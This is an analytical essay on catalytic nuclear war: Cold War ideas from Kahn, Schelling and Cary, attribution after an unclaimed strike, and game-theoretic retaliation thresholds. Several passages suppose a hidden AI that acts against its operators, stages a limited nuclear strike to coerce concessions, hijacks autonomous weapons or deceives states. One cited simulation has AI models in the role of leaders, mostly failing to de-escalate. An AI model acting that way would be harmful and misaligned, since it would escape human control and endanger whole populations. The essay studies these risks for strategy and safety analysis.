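# Catalytic nuclear war and the misattribution of a limited strike

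## The Cold War idea of a war started by a third party

A catalytic nuclear war is a nuclear war between two powers that a third party deliberately sets off. In the usual version, the third party explodes one or a few nuclear weapons on the territory of a great power and does not claim responsibility. The victim blames its main rival and retaliates with nuclear weapons, and the rival strikes back. American strategists developed the idea around 1960. They had in mind a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, set off by a small or newly nuclear state, often China.

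A government hit by a weapon of unknown origin has to determine who decided on the strike and caused it, which specialists call attribution. The third party gets the war it wants only if that government blames the wrong culprit. The third party could now also be a hidden AI, meaning an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes and whose part in the event nobody knows about. Such a system might carry out a limited strike, using one or a few weapons, to win a concession by threatening more. Whether governments would recognize coercion by an AI or blame a rival state depends largely on questions that strategists were already debating in the early 1960s.

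The term comes from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction between other substances without being consumed. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, uses this property to explain the term in the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, writing that the third party starts the process and comes through it unscathed. A small amount of catalyst can also have a large effect, and the energy comes from the reactants, here the arsenals, war plans and mutual fear that the two powers have built up on their own. The comparison can mislead, though, because chemists call a substance a catalyst after they have seen the reaction run. Calling a covert strike catalytic in advance assumes that the two powers would react to it, which is the point in dispute.

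In *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn gave the standard motive for starting such a war, which is that a power ranked third, fourth or fifth in the world would rise two places if it got the top two to destroy each other. He listed five ways a nuclear war might begin, roughly in order of likelihood, and put catalytic war last, behind accident, contests of commitment in which neither side will back down, deliberate calculation, and escalation. He considered even accident improbable. One reason he ranked catalytic war so low was that it would be so dangerous for the instigator that he found it hard to picture a government deciding on it and carrying it through. The weightier reason was that the United States and the Soviet Union would probably adopt forces that react slowly, with many stops on the way to all-out war. He did allow that a third party with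 a large enough arsenal might succeed if it tried hard enough.

He took a second kind of catalytic war more seriously, in which a desperate nation has a problem that only a bigger war can solve. India, losing a war to China, might try by any means to get the United States to strike China and Russia. Or China, hard pressed over Taiwan, might tell Moscow that it was about to attack the United States and that the Americans would hit the Soviet Union in any case. The political scientist Vipin Narang has since used "catalytic" for a related strategy, in which a small nuclear state tries to get a patron, usually the United States, to intervene on its behalf by hinting that it may use its nuclear weapons. He finds this strategy in South Africa and, in earlier decades, in Israel and Pakistan. Such a state wants its patron to know who is making the threat, whereas a state that instigates a war between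 two great powers gains most if neither learns of its part.

### Wars that resemble it

Nobody intends an accidental war. Kahn's examples were geese that look like bombers on a radar screen, a meteorite that looks like a missile, and a chain of alerts in which each side reads the other's precautions as preparations for attack. A third party deliberately provokes a catalytic war, but after the explosion the victim's leaders face the kind of ambiguous evidence and shortage of time that a false alarm would have given them.

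In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) grouped accidents, false alarms and mischief together because they lead to war only through someone's decision. "Accidents do not cause war," he wrote. "Decisions cause war." He wanted governments to prevent accidents and also to constrain the decisions that an accident might trigger, and he treated the whole matter as a problem of deterrence. He argued that making war look worse to the enemy than peace is not enough. During a scare, the enemy compares starting a war with waiting and perhaps suffering a worse one, so striking first must look bad even by that comparison. The same reasoning applies to catalytic war, where the third party can supply an explosion but someone else must decide to go to war.

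Unauthorized launch is closely related to catalytic war. Schelling's favourite example was the novel *Red Alert*, in which an American general, convinced that war with Russia is coming anyway, sets out to commit his country to it on his own initiative. The general and the bombers are American, but the president has not ordered an attack. If the Russians blame the United States, they are right about where the weapons were made but wrong about who decided to use them. In the standard catalytic case, the victim is wrong about both. A hidden AI would fit neither case well, because it would be inside an organization, like the general, but would pursue its own aims, like the ambitious third nation.

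In escalation, a smaller war or crisis grows into a large one. Pool (1961), in *On Escalation and Deterrence*, considered this by far the most important route to nuclear war and remarked that strategists tended to add catalytic war to their lists as an afterthought. The parties to an escalating war may misjudge how far the other side will go, but they know whom they are fighting. Kahn blurred the distinction between escalation and catalytic war when he suggested that any use of military or diplomatic power that embroils larger nations might be called catalytic. The First World War fits that definition, with Serbia and Austria as the instigators, even though every government in 1914 knew who had declared war on whom. The broad definition has its uses, but it leaves out confusion about who attacked, which is the feature that matters most for a strike of unknown origin.

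A false flag is an attack arranged so that someone else takes the blame. A covert catalytic strike is one kind, but one of the two belligerents can also stage a false flag, as Kahn (1962) described in *Some Problems in the Near Future*. He argued that large nations dislike looking like aggressors and find it almost impossible to make a small country seem dangerous enough to justify an attack, but that this changes once the small country has nuclear weapons. The large power can then arrange or fake a missile launch by the small one, and issue ultimatums or disarm it by force while onlookers applaud. The large power in Kahn's scenario wants the fight and knows how it really began, whereas in a catalytic war both belligerents are deceived and neither wanted to fight.

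A government can also blame the wrong enemy without anybody having planned it. Schelling retold the plot of Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, in which Albania bombs Naples and a bomb of unknown origin falls on Tel Aviv. The British and Americans then make threatening gestures at Cairo, Cairo bombs Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia. This is misattribution but not a catalytic war, because no third party set out to make the great powers fight.

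### Kahn's two cities

The false-flag passage comes from Kahn's book *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, in a list of ten dangers he expected in a world where many states held nuclear weapons. The tenth was "catalytic and anonymous war". Kahn asked how a nation should react if two of its cities were destroyed by missiles from Polaris-type submarines, an American design that fires from under water. He thought the nation presumably could not tell which of several countries had fired. He added that if one country were the obvious suspect, a third power might run even less risk in launching the attack.

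That short passage describes two situations. In the first, several states own such submarines and none stands out, so the victim has no clear target. Anonymity protects the attacker, who is one suspect among several, but does not give it a war between the other two powers. In the second, the victim has a bitter rival and suspects it at once. The attacker can then hide behind the hostility between the two great powers and get the war it wants, because the victim already believes that its rival is capable of such an act and may see no need to look further. Kahn's remark that a third party might aggravate a crisis already under way fits this second situation, since a victim in a crisis already has a suspect.

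Kahn described a mechanism in which prior suspicion takes the place of evidence, but he never answered his own question about how the nation would react. His remark about the obvious candidate concerns the attacker's safety, and the attacker could be safe even if the victim blamed the wrong government for ten years without retaliating. He called the subject too complicated to judge without working through many scenarios, and he did not work through any in these pages.

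Kahn thought the instigator need not be a state, because portable bombs would let private groups provoke a war between two nations. In the same year, *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, set out a theory of the kind of war that Kahn and Pool had found at the bottom of other people's lists and their own. The idea never became respectable. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, conceded that many had considered it unworkable, but argued for reviving it because a third party may no longer need a bomb of its own.

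### The memorandum on a nuclear-armed China

At least one Cold War planner, John B. Cary (1962), judged that a third party's scheme to start a war would work. Cary was a retired US Air Force major general who had directed operations at NATO's military headquarters in Europe. His memorandum, *Military Implications of a Communist Chinese Nuclear Capability*, was dated 31 August, less than two months before the Cuban missile crisis. He wrote it for Study PACIFICA, an analysis of China's emergence as a nuclear power that the Institute for Defense Analyses was preparing for the Department of Defense.

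China had no bomb yet. American intelligence expected a first test within two or three years (it came in October 1964), and Cary used an estimate that China would have about twelve 20-kiloton bombs by the end of 1964. In a general war, by which he meant an all-out struggle between the United States and the Soviet Union with the survival of both at stake, so small an arsenal would hardly matter, because the Soviet Union could already deliver a massive attack on the United States and hit every important target in the western Pacific at the same time. But a dozen bombs might be enough to start such a war. Cary thought China might be tempted to use one or more of them covertly if its leaders believed that the superpowers would then destroy each other and leave China relatively undamaged.

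He judged that the attempt would probably succeed. A few nuclear explosions on American or Soviet soil, or even one, "could and today probably would" lead to a thermonuclear exchange, provided that nobody could immediately identify the explosion as domestic in origin. A country that knew that one of its own bombs had gone off by accident would have no one to retaliate against.

The first of Cary's three reasons was the tension between the superpowers. Tension makes a deliberate attack believable, so leaders assume the worst instead of looking for an innocent explanation, as they would in a calmer year.

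The second was that the United States and the Soviet Union had only each other as a dangerous nuclear enemy, so each could attribute an attack by elimination. American leaders in 1962 did not need to analyse debris to name a suspect, because only one hostile state could have carried out an attack. Soviet leaders would have reasoned in much the same way, since their other nuclear-armed opponents were America's allies. This is the extreme case of the condition that Kahn's "obvious candidate" describes.

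Cary's third reason was that each side's strike forces were vulnerable to the other's, so both had to keep them on a hair trigger, even if with safeguards. Schelling had explained the logic two years earlier. A country can wait for better evidence of whether a war has begun if it gains nothing by striking an hour sooner and loses nothing by striking an hour later, but not if its bombers and missiles will be destroyed within the hour. Worse, each side knows that the other feels the same urgency, so each has to fear that the other will strike out of fear.

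A third party's bomb could start a war even when the victim suspects no one, because the innocent rival may expect to be blamed and attack first. Kahn imagined the same sequence starting with an accident, in which an American submarine fires on the United States and its captain manages to warn Washington before the missiles land. The Soviets see explosions on American soil and know they did not cause them, but they may doubt that the Americans will wait to find that out, so they may decide to strike first. The Americans, who know the truth, may strike because they cannot be sure what the Soviets are thinking.

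Cary's reasons reinforce each other. Suspicion of a single enemy is less dangerous if the victim's forces can survive while it investigates, and haste is less dangerous if suspicion does not fall on a single enemy. He did not say whether the danger would disappear if one condition no longer held, and he cited no exercise or historical case to support "probably". The memorandum as a whole draws on consultations with military, diplomatic and intelligence officials and on some broad war-gaming, so his judgment is best read as an informed officer's opinion of how the forces of his day would behave. It conflicts with Kahn's opinion that an attack by a single aircraft was most unlikely to start a war, but less than it first appears. Kahn assumed slow-reacting forces that he expected both sides to adopt, while Cary described the forces they already had. Kahn's low ranking also covered the whole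 sequence, including the unlikely decision to attempt such an attack, whereas Cary considered only what would happen after a bomb had gone off.

### Why Cary expected the danger to fade

In the next paragraph Cary predicted that the reflex would weaken as time passed and as China and other countries built nuclear forces, however modest. He reasoned that if Moscow decided to attack the United States, its first concern would be American retaliation, so it would have to destroy most of the American force in one blow. One or two explosions would destroy almost none of that force and would alert the rest. An attack small enough for China to mount in secret would therefore be foolhardy for a superpower. So if only one or two weapons have gone off, an American president or a Soviet leader has a reason to suspect someone other than the rival superpower.

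Arithmetic in Kahn's 1960 essay gives an idea of the gap in size between a Soviet disarming strike and a small Chinese attack. Kahn supposed that the American bomber force depended on about fifty home bases and that the Soviets had 300 missiles, six for each base, every one with an even chance of working. A base survives only if all six of its missiles fail, which has a probability of (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64. The probability that no base survives is then (63/64)^50, about 46 per cent (Kahn called it better than even, which is slightly too high). So 300 missiles would have a roughly even chance of disarming the bombers, though Kahn warned that real attacks would be less predictable. Twelve Chinese bombs, even if each destroyed a base, would leave thirty-eight bases working.

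A tiny attack was just as foolish for a superpower in August 1962 as it would be in 1972, so the argument from scale does not explain why one explosion "today" would probably bring on a war. Cary did not discuss this difficulty, but the answer has to lie in his third reason. A single explosion looks the same whether it is the whole attack or the first weapon of three hundred, and leaders can tell which only by waiting. Leaders whose forces are vulnerable may feel unable to wait, but those with a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate, can count the explosions and then draw Cary's inference. His forecast therefore depended on safer forces at least as much as on the number of nuclear states, the only change he named.

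The inference also supports less than his wording suggests. A strike's small size is evidence against an all-out attack by the rival, but much weaker evidence against an unauthorized launch by one of the rival's officers or a deliberately limited strike. Kahn's 1962 list opens with that last possibility, in which a country fires one or two nuclear weapons early in a quarrel as a demonstration. A victim who had read Kahn would have had less trouble believing that Moscow was behind a single explosion. Nobody in 1962 had tested whether leaders under attack would use the scale of a strike to judge who launched it. Cary claimed only that a minor strike should not set off an "immediate" exchange, so one could still follow later if an investigation reached the wrong conclusion.

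Kahn feared the spread of nuclear weapons because each new nuclear state might instigate a war between others. Cary found some comfort in it because a larger number of possible suspects made blame less automatic. Both can be right, since Kahn was considering how many governments could make the attempt and Cary how likely an attempt was to work. The total risk could rise or fall, and neither man tried to calculate it. Cary did not want to rely on his own forecast, so he advised Washington to assure China that it was on the target list for any such war, so that China could not expect to start one and escape unharmed.

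## The view that the main rival would be blamed and war would follow

Cary expected leaders to blame the main rival less automatically as more countries acquired the bomb. Anyone who thinks a hidden attacker could still start the war it wants has to explain why leaders today would blame the wrong country and act before the mistake was corrected. In the best explanation, sensible leaders take one defensible step after another until neither side dares to wait.

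### From the explosion to the first reprisal

If a nuclear weapon destroyed part of a city and nobody claimed it, officials would first consider the nine governments that own such weapons. Hayes (2018), in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War*, ranks them by reach, with the United States first, Russia and China as its global peers, Britain and France next, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea last. Once an American president rules out friendly governments, only a few remain. The list stays this short only if officials consider owners before theft, accidents or less familiar causes, which seems likely in institutions that routinely monitor other states. A hidden AI would probably not be on the list. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, say that traditional defence planning focuses on human adversaries,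 whether governments or groups, and overlooks self-directed AI.

Leaders would then blame the possible attacker they already considered most hostile, if they treated their existing beliefs about a rival as evidence about this attack. Johnson expects that they would, because people in a crisis tend to see what they expect to see. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes a case that gives this some historical support. The KGB developed a computer program, VRYAN, to identify when only a pre-emptive strike could stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to feed it reports that matched what Soviet leaders already feared, and its assessments then reinforced the fear. But this went on for years and ended without an attack, so the case is better evidence that leaders would suspect their main rival than that war would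 follow.

Cary's argument from scale is weak against a deliberately limited strike. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Russia and Pakistan have both indicated that they might use limited nuclear strikes to end a conventional war they were losing, and China may be considering something similar. If American forces were winning such a war and a single nuclear weapon exploded, their officers would recognise the move from their own planning. The small size of the strike would make the rival a less likely suspect in a calm period but a more likely one during such a war, so the view is much stronger for a strike in the middle of a war.

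Leaders must also believe that they cannot wait. Generous and colleagues think that an attacker using nuclear weapons could not currently expect to avoid being identified, given launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics, although AI might change that. If they are right, mistaken blame leads to war mainly when leaders act before the evidence comes in. Leaders might do so if they expected a second weapon to kill them or cut them off from their forces. Several former officers say the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter because of this fear. Once someone activated it in a crisis, its sensors would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the system would check whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it could not, and no order to halt came, it would hand launch authority to duty officers in a bunker after a delay of between fifteen minutes and an hour. No step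 required anyone to establish whose bomb it was. But the officers said Perimeter was meant to spare Soviet leaders the pressure to fire on an ambiguous warning, so it is evidence both of that pressure and of one way to relieve it.

A government that has just lost part of a city will put its forces on alert whatever it thinks about the culprit. But as Horowitz and colleagues point out, a nation preparing to launch under attack can look much like one preparing to strike first. Robert Ayson's 2010 article on the "catalytic effects" of nuclear terrorism centers on this kind of misreading. In his scenario, terrorists set off a bomb in the United States, Washington raises its alert level, and Moscow or Beijing takes the alert as a sign that the Americans mean to attack. Ayson, in the passage that Hayes quotes, calls it only "just possible" that a terrorist attack could lead to a massive exchange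 between states. Hayes extends the point to all the nuclear powers at once. Each will choose its moves partly by guessing how the others will read them, and they may have no common picture of what is going on. The misreading would last only if reassurance failed, which could easily happen because a guilty rival would deny responsibility just as an innocent one would.

For war to follow, the victim must finally retaliate against the rival, and the rival must fire back. The victim might choose a small reprisal, such as striking one base in return for the one it lost, and hope the exchange stops there. A guilty rival could accept that loss as a risk it had taken. An innocent rival would see an unprovoked nuclear attack, and it could not end the conflict by halting its aggression, because there was none. No government has ever answered a nuclear strike with nuclear weapons, so the evidence on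 this step is poor. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports on simulated crises in which AI models played the leaders. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions where the response could be observed, and after 18 per cent of those at the threshold of tactical nuclear use. This is a hint at most, because language models may not act as governments would and each player knew who had attacked it.

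The argument therefore needs five things to go wrong in a row: a wrong shortlist of suspects, a wrong choice of culprit, too much haste, a misread alert, and a reprisal that the other side answers. If each had an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it, war would follow about one time in three (0.8^5 = 0.33). For war to be more likely than not, as Cary's "probably would" implies, each step needs a chance of about 87 per cent. At 50 per cent per step, the chance of war falls to 3 per cent. Nobody knows the true numbers, but anyone confident that war would follow must be even more confident in each step. A defender of the view can answer that the steps are linked, because a severe crisis makes all of them more likely, and that a third party can choose when to act.

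### The conditions of 1962 in 2026

Tension between the great powers, one of the three conditions behind Cary's judgment, plainly holds today. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how competition over advanced AI could add to the older quarrel over Taiwan, which supplies a large share of the world's advanced chips. They think the United States or China might risk nuclear war, as Washington did over Cuba, to stop the other from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the other's AI systems were plainly improving rapidly. But they also think that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, and that China does not yet appear bent on racing. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that Russia's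 leaders saw their country as increasingly insecure and that its military was weighing pre-emptive strikes more seriously. Leaders in any of these capitals would find an attack by a rival believable.

The second, a single dangerous nuclear enemy, no longer exists, at least for Washington. Hayes describes the United States, Russia and China as a nuclear triangle in which each targets the other two. An American president would thus have two main suspects after an unclaimed explosion, which should delay a decision about whom to blame unless a crisis with one of them had already made it the presumed attacker. Russia and China are closer to the old position, since each has the United States as its one obvious superpower enemy. India and Pakistan may be closest of all, although India also has to worry about China. Having more rivals also means that more governments could misread what the victim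 does next. An alert that Washington aims at Russia is visible in China too, and Hayes finds few shared "rules of the road" between most nuclear-armed states.

The third, vulnerable forces on a hair trigger, is harder to judge. Alert postures have changed less than one might expect. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in its 2025 yearbook that about 2,100 warheads sat on ballistic missiles at high operational alert. Nearly all were American or Russian, though the institute thought that China might now keep some warheads on missiles in peacetime. But forces on high alert are not necessarily as vulnerable as Cary's bombers. A country with missile submarines at sea can wait a week after losing a city and still retaliate. Horowitz and colleagues point out that to destroy such a fleet, an attacker would need to detect, classify and track each boat and bring a weapon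 within range, for all of them at nearly the same time. They conclude that fears of AI making the oceans transparent are probably overstated.

Leaders' beliefs about their forces may matter more than the engineering. By the same account, Chinese officials worry most about false negatives, in which their warning systems miss an attack, whereas American officials worry first about false alarms. A government that mainly fears missing an attack has more reason to act on thin evidence. Rendall and colleagues argue more generally that fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to fire even if the fear is unjustified.

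Launch on warning, the practice of firing in response to sensor reports before an attack lands, has little to do with the first explosion, because that weapon has already gone off. It becomes dangerous some hours later, when both sides are on alert and half expect an attack, because a false alarm on either side's screens would look like a real attack. Automation could shorten that period further. Rendall and colleagues note that several governments have recently given assurances that humans will keep control of launch decisions, but doubt that every nuclear power would hold to them.

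The Cold War's record of restraint may have depended on conditions that would be missing in a future crisis, which is perhaps the strongest reason to doubt that restraint would hold. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which is mainly about how proxy wars might draw in great powers, attributes that record to crisis management: communication channels built up over decades, hours in which to decide, and red lines that both sides recognised. A conflict fought with AI might lack some of these. The paper also acknowledges that leaders did de-escalate under great pressure and that AI may help crisis management as much as it harms it.

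### Third parties that need no bomb

In the scenarios so far, the hidden attacker has a nuclear weapon, which few third parties have. In Johnson's proposed version, the third party instead misleads two nuclear states about each other, by deceiving their leaders, publics or warning systems, so that one of them launches the first nuclear strike. Johnson later gave the subject a chapter in the book *AI and the Bomb*. In *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), the reviewer for the Arms Control Association called the book the most important recent one about preventing nuclear war.

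In the Modern War Institute article, Johnson sketches three fictional scenarios. In one, a non-state group deceives two rival states into blaming each other, and one of them, convinced that an attack is coming, strikes first. In another, false reports during a tense period suggest that one state is moving its mobile missiles, and its rival cannot check them in time. In the last, a state hires proxies to plant fabricated evidence that a second state's commanders are plotting to attack a third state. Johnson allows that the missile scenario could end differently if someone exposed the false reports or if the accused government reassured its rival through a back channel.

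These scenarios describe what could happen but give no guide to how often it would. The closest thing to data in the article is an incident from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. It is alarming that a minister responded publicly to a false report as if it were true, but nothing suggests that any forces moved, and the Israeli defence ministry soon debunked the report. Hayes also warns that there is no objective basis for strategic analysts' estimates of the chance of nuclear war between states, which range from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year.

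Johnson uses the term "double-sided catalytic attack" for a case in which each of two states believes that the other has attacked it. He has cyberattacks in mind, but both states could also suffer unclaimed nuclear explosions. When only one state has lost a city, its rival knows itself to be innocent, has nothing to avenge and can offer help. When both have, each has its own dead and its own reason to disbelieve the other's denials, so there is no calmer party. But each government also knows that it did not bomb its rival, so if the rival really has been bombed, somebody else did it. The victim of a single strike lacks this clue. Leaders can draw that conclusion only if they trust their own chain of command and do not think the rival's explosion was an accident, staged or an unauthorised reprisal by their own side. A double-sided strike might therefore be more dangerous than a single one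 in the first hour, but easier to recognise as a third party's work after that.

Horowitz and colleagues describe a scenario closer to that of a hidden AI. A third party watches two of its nuclear-armed adversaries fight a limited conventional war, takes control of an autonomous system that one of them has fielded, and uses it to attack targets that both had so far spared. The side under attack would have little time to ask who was behind it and, like the Russians in *Red Alert*, would blame the machine's owner for somebody else's decision. Unfamiliarity with autonomous systems would make this worse, since nobody has much experience of how they behave when they malfunction, are hijacked, or follow orders. Horowitz and colleagues argue that unwanted conventional escalation brings countries closer to nuclear war, even though the third party in their scenario does not fire a nuclear weapon.

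They wrote before the current generation of AI and had mostly rule-based automation in mind. A present-day system acting against its operators' wishes could be both the hijacker and the hijacked machine. Their case for optimism is also dated, but it may still hold. Automated analysis could quickly show leaders that no larger attack is coming, which would give them more time.

### When a provocation makes two wary states fight

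*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), by Baliga and Sjöström, uses game theory to explain why two governments that both want peace would let a third party push them into war. Two leaders, A and B, each choose between a hawkish action and a dovish one, without knowing how averse the other is to aggression. Some leaders would attack whatever the other did, some never would, and others prefer peace but would rather attack than be caught unprepared. Before A and B choose, an "extremist" with inside knowledge of A does something provocative in public.

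The payoffs below use their formula with invented numbers. A side loses 10 if it is caught unprepared, gains 2 if it takes advantage of a peaceful opponent, and loses 4 whenever it attacks.

| A's choice | B attacks | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | −4 | −2 |
| A holds back | −10 | 0 |

A does best by doing whatever B does. If p is the probability that B attacks, A's expected payoff is −2 − 2p from attacking and −10p from holding back, so A attacks once p is above one quarter. At a 10 per cent risk, holding back gives −1 and attacking gives −2.2, so A holds back, but at 50 per cent the payoffs are −5 and −3, so A attacks. If B has the same payoffs, anything that raises both leaders' estimates of the risk above one quarter leads both to attack, and each gets −4 instead of the 0 they would get if both held back.

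In the model, the fear is justified. The extremist provokes only when A is the kind of leader who would otherwise have kept the peace but will attack out of fear. B understands this, concludes that A is about to attack, and attacks too unless B is a leader who never would. A expects this and attacks. Baliga and Sjöström's examples include the 2001 attack on the Indian Parliament by militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence service, after which India mobilised and Pakistan moved troops to the Indian border. In a catalytic war, a false belief would have the same effect as the provocation. The victim thinks that its rival has already attacked, the rival sees that the victim thinks so, and both sharply raise their estimates of p.

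High tension helps the provocateur. If each side already puts the risk at 20 per cent, a small scare is enough to push it past the threshold, but from 2 per cent it takes a large one. Baliga and Sjöström show something similar for a provocateur who does not know how A will react. When tension is low, the provocation can backfire, leaving A peaceful and B more aggressive. They also explain why the two leaders cannot agree to ignore the incident. Each wants the other to stand down regardless of its own plans, so an appeal for calm carries no information about those plans. A leader who does not respond may also look weak at home.

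The third party in the model differs from a typical catalytic attacker. It wants A to be aggressive and would prefer B to stay peaceful, whereas Kahn's ambitious power wanted both to attack. An AI that used a limited strike to win a concession would differ even more. It would gain nothing from a war between two states that had never noticed its demand, and it might lose the data centres it runs on. Because mistaken blame would defeat its plan, such a system would have a reason to identify itself, though it might not be believed.

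Two features of the model limit what it can prove about nuclear war. Everybody in it knows who the provocateur is and what the provocateur wants, so it has no misattribution. The hawkish provocateur also succeeds only in games where fear of attack makes a leader more inclined to attack, and cannot manipulate anyone in games where fear makes leaders back down. Baliga and Sjöström (2016), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found in a related bargaining model that fear makes leaders back down when conflict is very costly or moving first brings little advantage. Because nuclear war would be extremely costly, nuclear crises may be games of this kind. But in the same model, a higher cost of conflict also makes each side readier to issue challenges in the hope that the other will give way.

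If B's submarines would survive an attack and retaliate, A's payoffs for attacking in the table fall by 8, to −12 against a hostile B and −10 against a peaceful one. Holding back is then better in both cases, however frightened A is. In one extension, Baliga and Sjöström add a reward for a leader who answers the provocation when the public demands it. If that reward is 3, the payoffs for attacking rise to −9 and −7, and A attacks if p is above seven eighths, compared with one quarter when forces were vulnerable. A leader with secure forces and an angry public would therefore have to be nearly certain that the rival was hostile before going to war.

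## The view that leaders would hold back

A single nuclear explosion does not disarm a great power, and with missile submarines at sea, its leaders gain little by retaliating quickly. If they strike the wrong nuclear power, they bring on the war their weapons were supposed to prevent. Those who expect restraint think leaders would understand this even in the first hours and would wait until they knew more.

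Pool mentioned catalytic war only once in his 1961 paper on escalation, but his account of why wars stop growing gives a reason to expect restraint after an anonymous strike. He thought the most powerful barrier to escalation was the expectation that the next step would not be worthwhile, rather than morality or fear of angering the enemy. He thought each superpower would probably cut its losses rather than fire on the other's homeland, even with the vulnerable forces of 1961 and even during a limited nuclear war in Europe or Asia, because too many of the other's weapons would survive.

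A year later, Cary considered much the same forces and came close to the opposite conclusion. Part of the difference is that Pool had in mind a government that was losing a war abroad and could survive giving up Warsaw or West Berlin. A bomb on Moscow or Washington would be much harder to accept. Pool was also less confident than his conclusion suggests. He wrote that moderate probabilities were not good enough in such matters, and he wanted safer, slower-reacting forces.

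By the mid-1960s those forces were arriving. Brodie (1965), writing at the RAND Corporation, the US Air Force's research institute, argued in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* that hardened silos, concealment and mobility had drastically reduced the incentive to strike first. He also doubted that nuclear weapons provoke automatic reactions, because he thought people's fear and abhorrence of them made leaders less likely to fire them by reflex at any signal, including an enemy's use of one.

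There is historical evidence of restraint, but it comes from crises in which no one had used a nuclear weapon and no leader had just lost a city. Brodie reviewed Soviet conduct from the Berlin blockade to the Cuban crisis and found a government that liked to probe but took great care to avoid fighting American troops. He also reported that when President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba, the British Foreign Office expected the Russians to be in West Berlin the next day. They stayed out, which suggests that officials in a crisis can badly overestimate what a rival is about to do. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, cites a more recent case, the war in Ukraine, in which Vladimir Putin did not attack any country under American nuclear protection.

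War games offer less reassurance that leaders would hold back. In Proud Prophet, an American game of 1983 described in Military Strategy Magazine, the United States used a low-yield nuclear weapon to stop a Soviet advance in Europe, and the Soviet side answered with massive retaliation. Everyone in the game knew who had fired, so it did not test whether leaders would show restraint when unsure who had attacked them. Brodie thought that games could not settle such questions, because players never feel the dread and responsibility of real leaders and mostly act on their existing beliefs about how leaders behave.

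### How sure a leader would have to be

A short calculation gives the case for restraint a precise form. Let p be the probability that the suspected country is guilty, B the gain from hitting a guilty power, and C the cost of hitting an innocent one. Retaliation then has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive only if

p > C / (B + C).

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, derive the same rule in a model built mainly for cyberattacks, scaled so that B and C add up to 1. They say B could include stopping an attack still in progress, gaining a reputation for hitting back, and satisfying a desire for revenge. In the nuclear case, C is a war with a country that did not launch the strike and has strong reason to fire back.

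If a leader fears a mistaken nuclear war twenty times as much as he wants revenge (C = 20B), the probability of guilt, p, must exceed 20/21, or about 95 per cent, before he retaliates. The ratio of twenty is invented, but a ratio of ten still gives 91 per cent, and a ratio of fifty gives 98. An even chance of guilt would be enough only for a leader who wanted revenge as much as he feared a mistaken nuclear war, as some might on the first day.

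The rule understates the case for waiting because it assumes that leaders must strike now or never. Suppose that p is already 99 per cent, that an investigation will settle the matter within a month, and that the missiles will still be there when it does. Striking today is worth 0.99B − 0.01 × 20B, or 0.79B. Waiting, and then striking only if the suspect proves guilty, is worth 0.99B. If delay has no drawbacks and the investigation is sure to settle the matter, waiting is better than striking at any level of confidence short of certainty. In practice delay has drawbacks and some investigations never end, so the 95 per cent threshold applies once leaders no longer expect to learn anything more.

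Leaders can also respond without using nuclear weapons. *Escaping Paralysis* (2024), an article on countering a rival's nuclear escalation, describes a "conventional pause", in which the victim replies with conventional force and leaves the rival to decide whether to escalate further. A mistaken conventional attack does less harm than a mistaken nuclear one. If that harm is only twice the benefit of a justified conventional attack, the confidence needed to strike back falls to 67 per cent. This makes some violent response much more likely than a nuclear one, and an innocent nuclear power might not see an attack on its bases as a pause.

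Who applies the rule also matters. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models a hypothetical alliance whose members vote on whether to retaliate, and counts retaliation for a misattributed attack as a false positive. In simulations with four members, equal votes worked best and leaving the decision to a single member worked worst. Suppose, for example, that each of four people would blame a guilty rival 80 per cent of the time and an innocent one 20 per cent of the time. If one of them decides alone, as an American president does, an innocent rival faces a 20 per cent risk of attack. If three of the four must agree, the risk drops below 3 per cent, while a guilty rival still faces retaliation 82 per cent of the time. But this improvement depends on the four judging independently, which Aambø concedes is highly unlikely. Advisers who had read the same mistaken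 intelligence report would all make the same error.

A government that insists on 95 per cent certainty before it retaliates will spare some guilty attackers, and if attackers know this they may be bolder. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, pointed out a similar trade-off in warning systems, where, for a given budget, a system that mistakes fewer seagulls for bombers will also miss more bombers. Baliga and colleagues find that pursuing too much certainty can weaken deterrence.

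For nuclear attacks by states, this worry is probably small. In Aambø's model, an attacker goes ahead only if the chance of retaliation is below its gain from an unpunished attack divided by the sum of that gain and its loss from retaliation. If a state would gain 1 and lose 99, a risk above 1 per cent is enough to stop it. The worry remains for attackers that retaliation would barely hurt, which might include a scattered group or a hidden AI that could survive the loss of its operators' country.

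### How fear of another attack changes the rule

So far the victim has worried only about punishing the wrong country. After one explosion, leaders would also worry about the next. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, set out the logic of that fear for a government choosing between waiting and an all-out first strike. He gave each outcome a value and asked how likely an enemy attack would have to be before striking first looked better than waiting. His answer, which he called the critical risk, was

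(no war − striking first) / (no war − being struck first).

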